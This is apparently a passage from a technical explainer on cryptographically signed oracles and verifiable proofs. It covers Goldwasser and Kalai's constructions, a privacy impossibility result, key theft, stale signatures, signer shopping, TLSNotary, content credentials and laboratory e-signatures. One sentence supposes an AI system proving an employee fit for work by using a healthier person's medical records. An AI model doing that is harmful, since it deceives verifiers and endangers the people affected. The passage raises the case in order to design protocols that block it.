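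Goldwasser and Kalai construct proofs that users and auditors can pass on and check, even after the original source has disappeared. Their lower bound for public verification does not apply because it concerns oracles that do not sign their answers. The prover can also update the proof after each step. Unlike in their protocol for robust computations, the guarantee covers every intermediate state, including a running count.

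The soundness proof labels each possible state of the computation as reachable or unreachable with correct oracle answers. The starting state is reachable and a false "yes" is not, so a computation that ends in a false "yes" must contain a step from a reachable state to an unreachable one. That step either breaks the procedure's rules, which the proof system prevents, or uses a false answer with a valid signature, which is a forgery. The prover's proof is too short to contain the whole record, but a secret trapdoor makes it possible to extract a single step from it, and the public parameters conceal which step. The soundness proof compares neighboring steps to move the extraction point through the whole computation. The setup program discards the trapdoors, and the soundness proof does not cover a prover that has obtained them.

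As in the protocol with a secret key, the proofs get longer as the computation uses more memory. Goldwasser and Kalai can remove this dependence for deterministic computations with short questions and answers, because a deterministic computation has only one correct sequence of states. They describe their results on signed oracles as mainly conceptual, because the constructions adapt known techniques.

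### Why confidential data calls for signatures

Chiesa and colleagues studied signed oracles because they had found that some computations cannot be verified confidentially without them. A protocol is zero knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true. It is witness hiding, a weaker property, if the verifier cannot recover the prover's secret or find another that supports the same claim. Chiesa and colleagues prove that some computations with a random oracle do not even have a witness-hiding protocol.

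In their proof, the oracle is a table with one row per molecule and one column per test. The prover claims that some molecule passes every test, and its secret is which one. With four molecules and two tests, the table might look like this:

| Molecule | True results | Results the cheating prover pretends |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | fail, pass | fail, pass |
| 01 | fail, fail | **pass, pass** |
| 10 | pass, fail | pass, fail |
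| 11 | fail, fail | fail, fail |

In the true results, no molecule passes both tests, so the claim is false. The cheating prover picks molecule 01 at random and runs the honest prover's program as if 01 had passed. If the pretended results were true, an honest prover would send the same messages and the verifier would have to accept them. The verifier must therefore accept under the pretended results and reject under the true ones, although the prover's messages are the same. It can tell the two cases apart only by the laboratory's answers about molecule 01, so it has to ask about that molecule.

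The verifier must know which molecule to submit before it can ask. In a full-sized table with 100 tests and $2^{100}$ molecules, a billion random guesses would find a passing molecule with probability below one in $10^{20}$. The verifier must therefore have learned the secret from the prover. Afterward, anyone who can see the verifier's questions can have each molecule in them tested and pick out the one that passes.

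As in the theorem about the length of proofs, overwriting one molecule's row turns a random table with no passing molecule into a random table with exactly one. If the verifier rejects a true claim with probability at most 10% and accepts a false one with probability at most 10%, then among tables with exactly one passing molecule, it queries that molecule at least 45% of the time.

A second debater does not help with privacy. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the verifier. If only the prover knows it, the opponent and the verifier can pool what they learn and act as a single verifier that runs the opponent's program itself. This combined verifier has an ordinary protocol with one prover, so the impossibility theorem for privacy applies. That theorem does not limit the number of queries, but it does assume that the honest opponent is efficient, since an opponent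 with unlimited time could search the entire table. The same argument does not rule out efficient debate, because the combined verifier has to make all the opponent's queries as well as its own.

If the oracle signs its answers, the verifier does not have to submit the molecule. The prover keeps the molecule, the test results and the signatures secret, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that they are consistent. The laboratory still sees the molecule, so the prover has to trust it to keep the structure confidential.

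The public claim must identify what the secret data are about. Otherwise, in the medical case, an AI system could use a healthier person's records to prove that an employee is fit for work. So the physician's signature must tie the answer to the named employee's records.

### Who holds the key?

The physician or laboratory that answers the questions can hold the signing key. For a database or an AI model, Chiesa and colleagues suggest trusted hardware that runs the program and signs its output. The verifier also has to know that a key belongs to a real physician and not to the prover. Chiesa and Tromer describe a variant in which each device has its own key, which a trusted authority certifies. A medical licensing body could certify physicians' keys in the same way.

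Signed answers can still be wrong. Under the AND rule, one mistaken or bribed signer can change the result, and a client that never asks questions cannot notice. The procedure could require two signatures on every answer, but this doubles the signers' work and helps only if the two signers do not share an error or interest.

A prover can also deceive an honest signer. For example, if the prover sends a laboratory a harmless compound labeled as its toxic drug candidate, the laboratory will sign a real measurement of the wrong substance. The laboratory would have to confirm the compound's identity or state in the signed result that it relied on the label.

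If the prover steals a key, it can sign any answer, and its proofs look the same as honest ones. The owner can revoke the key after discovering the theft, but this also casts doubt on earlier honest proofs. A date in the signed answer does not help, because the thief can choose it. The client would need independent evidence that a proof existed before the theft, such as a timestamp from another organization. A proof that the prover updates after every step cannot leave out an old forgery, because each update builds on everything before it.

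### Old answers and favorable signers

A lawyer might accept a clause in March and reject it in June, after a court ruling. Both signatures remain valid, so a prover could still use the one from March. For databases, Goldwasser and Kalai suggest including a version identifier in each query. The claim the client checks must also specify the version. Otherwise, a prover that can choose among 50 versions will choose the most favorable one.

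A prover can also ask several signers and report only the answer it prefers. Suppose each physician has a 20% chance of wrongly declaring an employee fit, independently of the others. If the prover asks ten physicians, there is an 89% chance that at least one will sign the wrong answer. A proof that contains only this answer is valid, and the verifier can't tell from it that the prover asked nine other physicians. Experts disagree often enough for this to matter, as Kunz and colleagues found for psychiatrists' ratings of work capacity.

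To prevent this, the procedure can specify the signer before the prover asks anyone, or an independent party can assign one. The same problem arises with a single laboratory if the prover can order a noisy test ten times and keep the best result. Recording first answers and fixing the wording of the questions in advance prevents this.

### Signing web pages and laboratory results

Most websites do not sign their pages in a form that a third party can check later. Under TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, the server proves its identity with a signature at the start of the connection, but the browser and the server then protect the page with keys they share. A user who has these keys could fabricate a recording of the session, so a recording does not prove to anyone else what the site sent.

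Protocols such as TLSNotary avoid this problem by splitting the browser's part of the keys between the prover and a notary, so that neither can forge the server's messages alone. At the end, the notary can sign a statement that a server for a particular web address sent certain data in that session. The website does not have to change anything. The statement does not certify that the data were true or that other visitors would have received the same page, and a notary that colludes with the prover can forge it. A client can act as the notary itself to avoid relying on an outside one, but then it has to be online when the prover visits the page.

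The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry standards body, publishes a format for content credentials, which attach signed information to images, videos and documents. The information can include the camera or program that made a file and the edits it went through. A valid credential shows that the signer made these statements and that nobody has changed the file since, but not that a photograph's caption is accurate. A prover can also remove a credential that hurts its case, so a procedure that relies on credentials has to reject files without one.

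Laboratories already sign records electronically, but often not cryptographically. US Food and Drug Administration rules for electronic records (21 CFR Part 11) require a signed record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review or approval. A user name and password can be enough to sign. Such a signature documents who approved a result within the laboratory's own system, but an outside client cannot check it with a public key.

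Digital calibration certificates, which Germany's national metrology institute helped develop, carry cryptographic signatures. They certify how far an instrument's readings deviated from a reference at the time of calibration, but don't cover the samples it measured afterward. To act as a signed oracle, a laboratory would have to sign each result together with the identity of the sample, the test method and the date.
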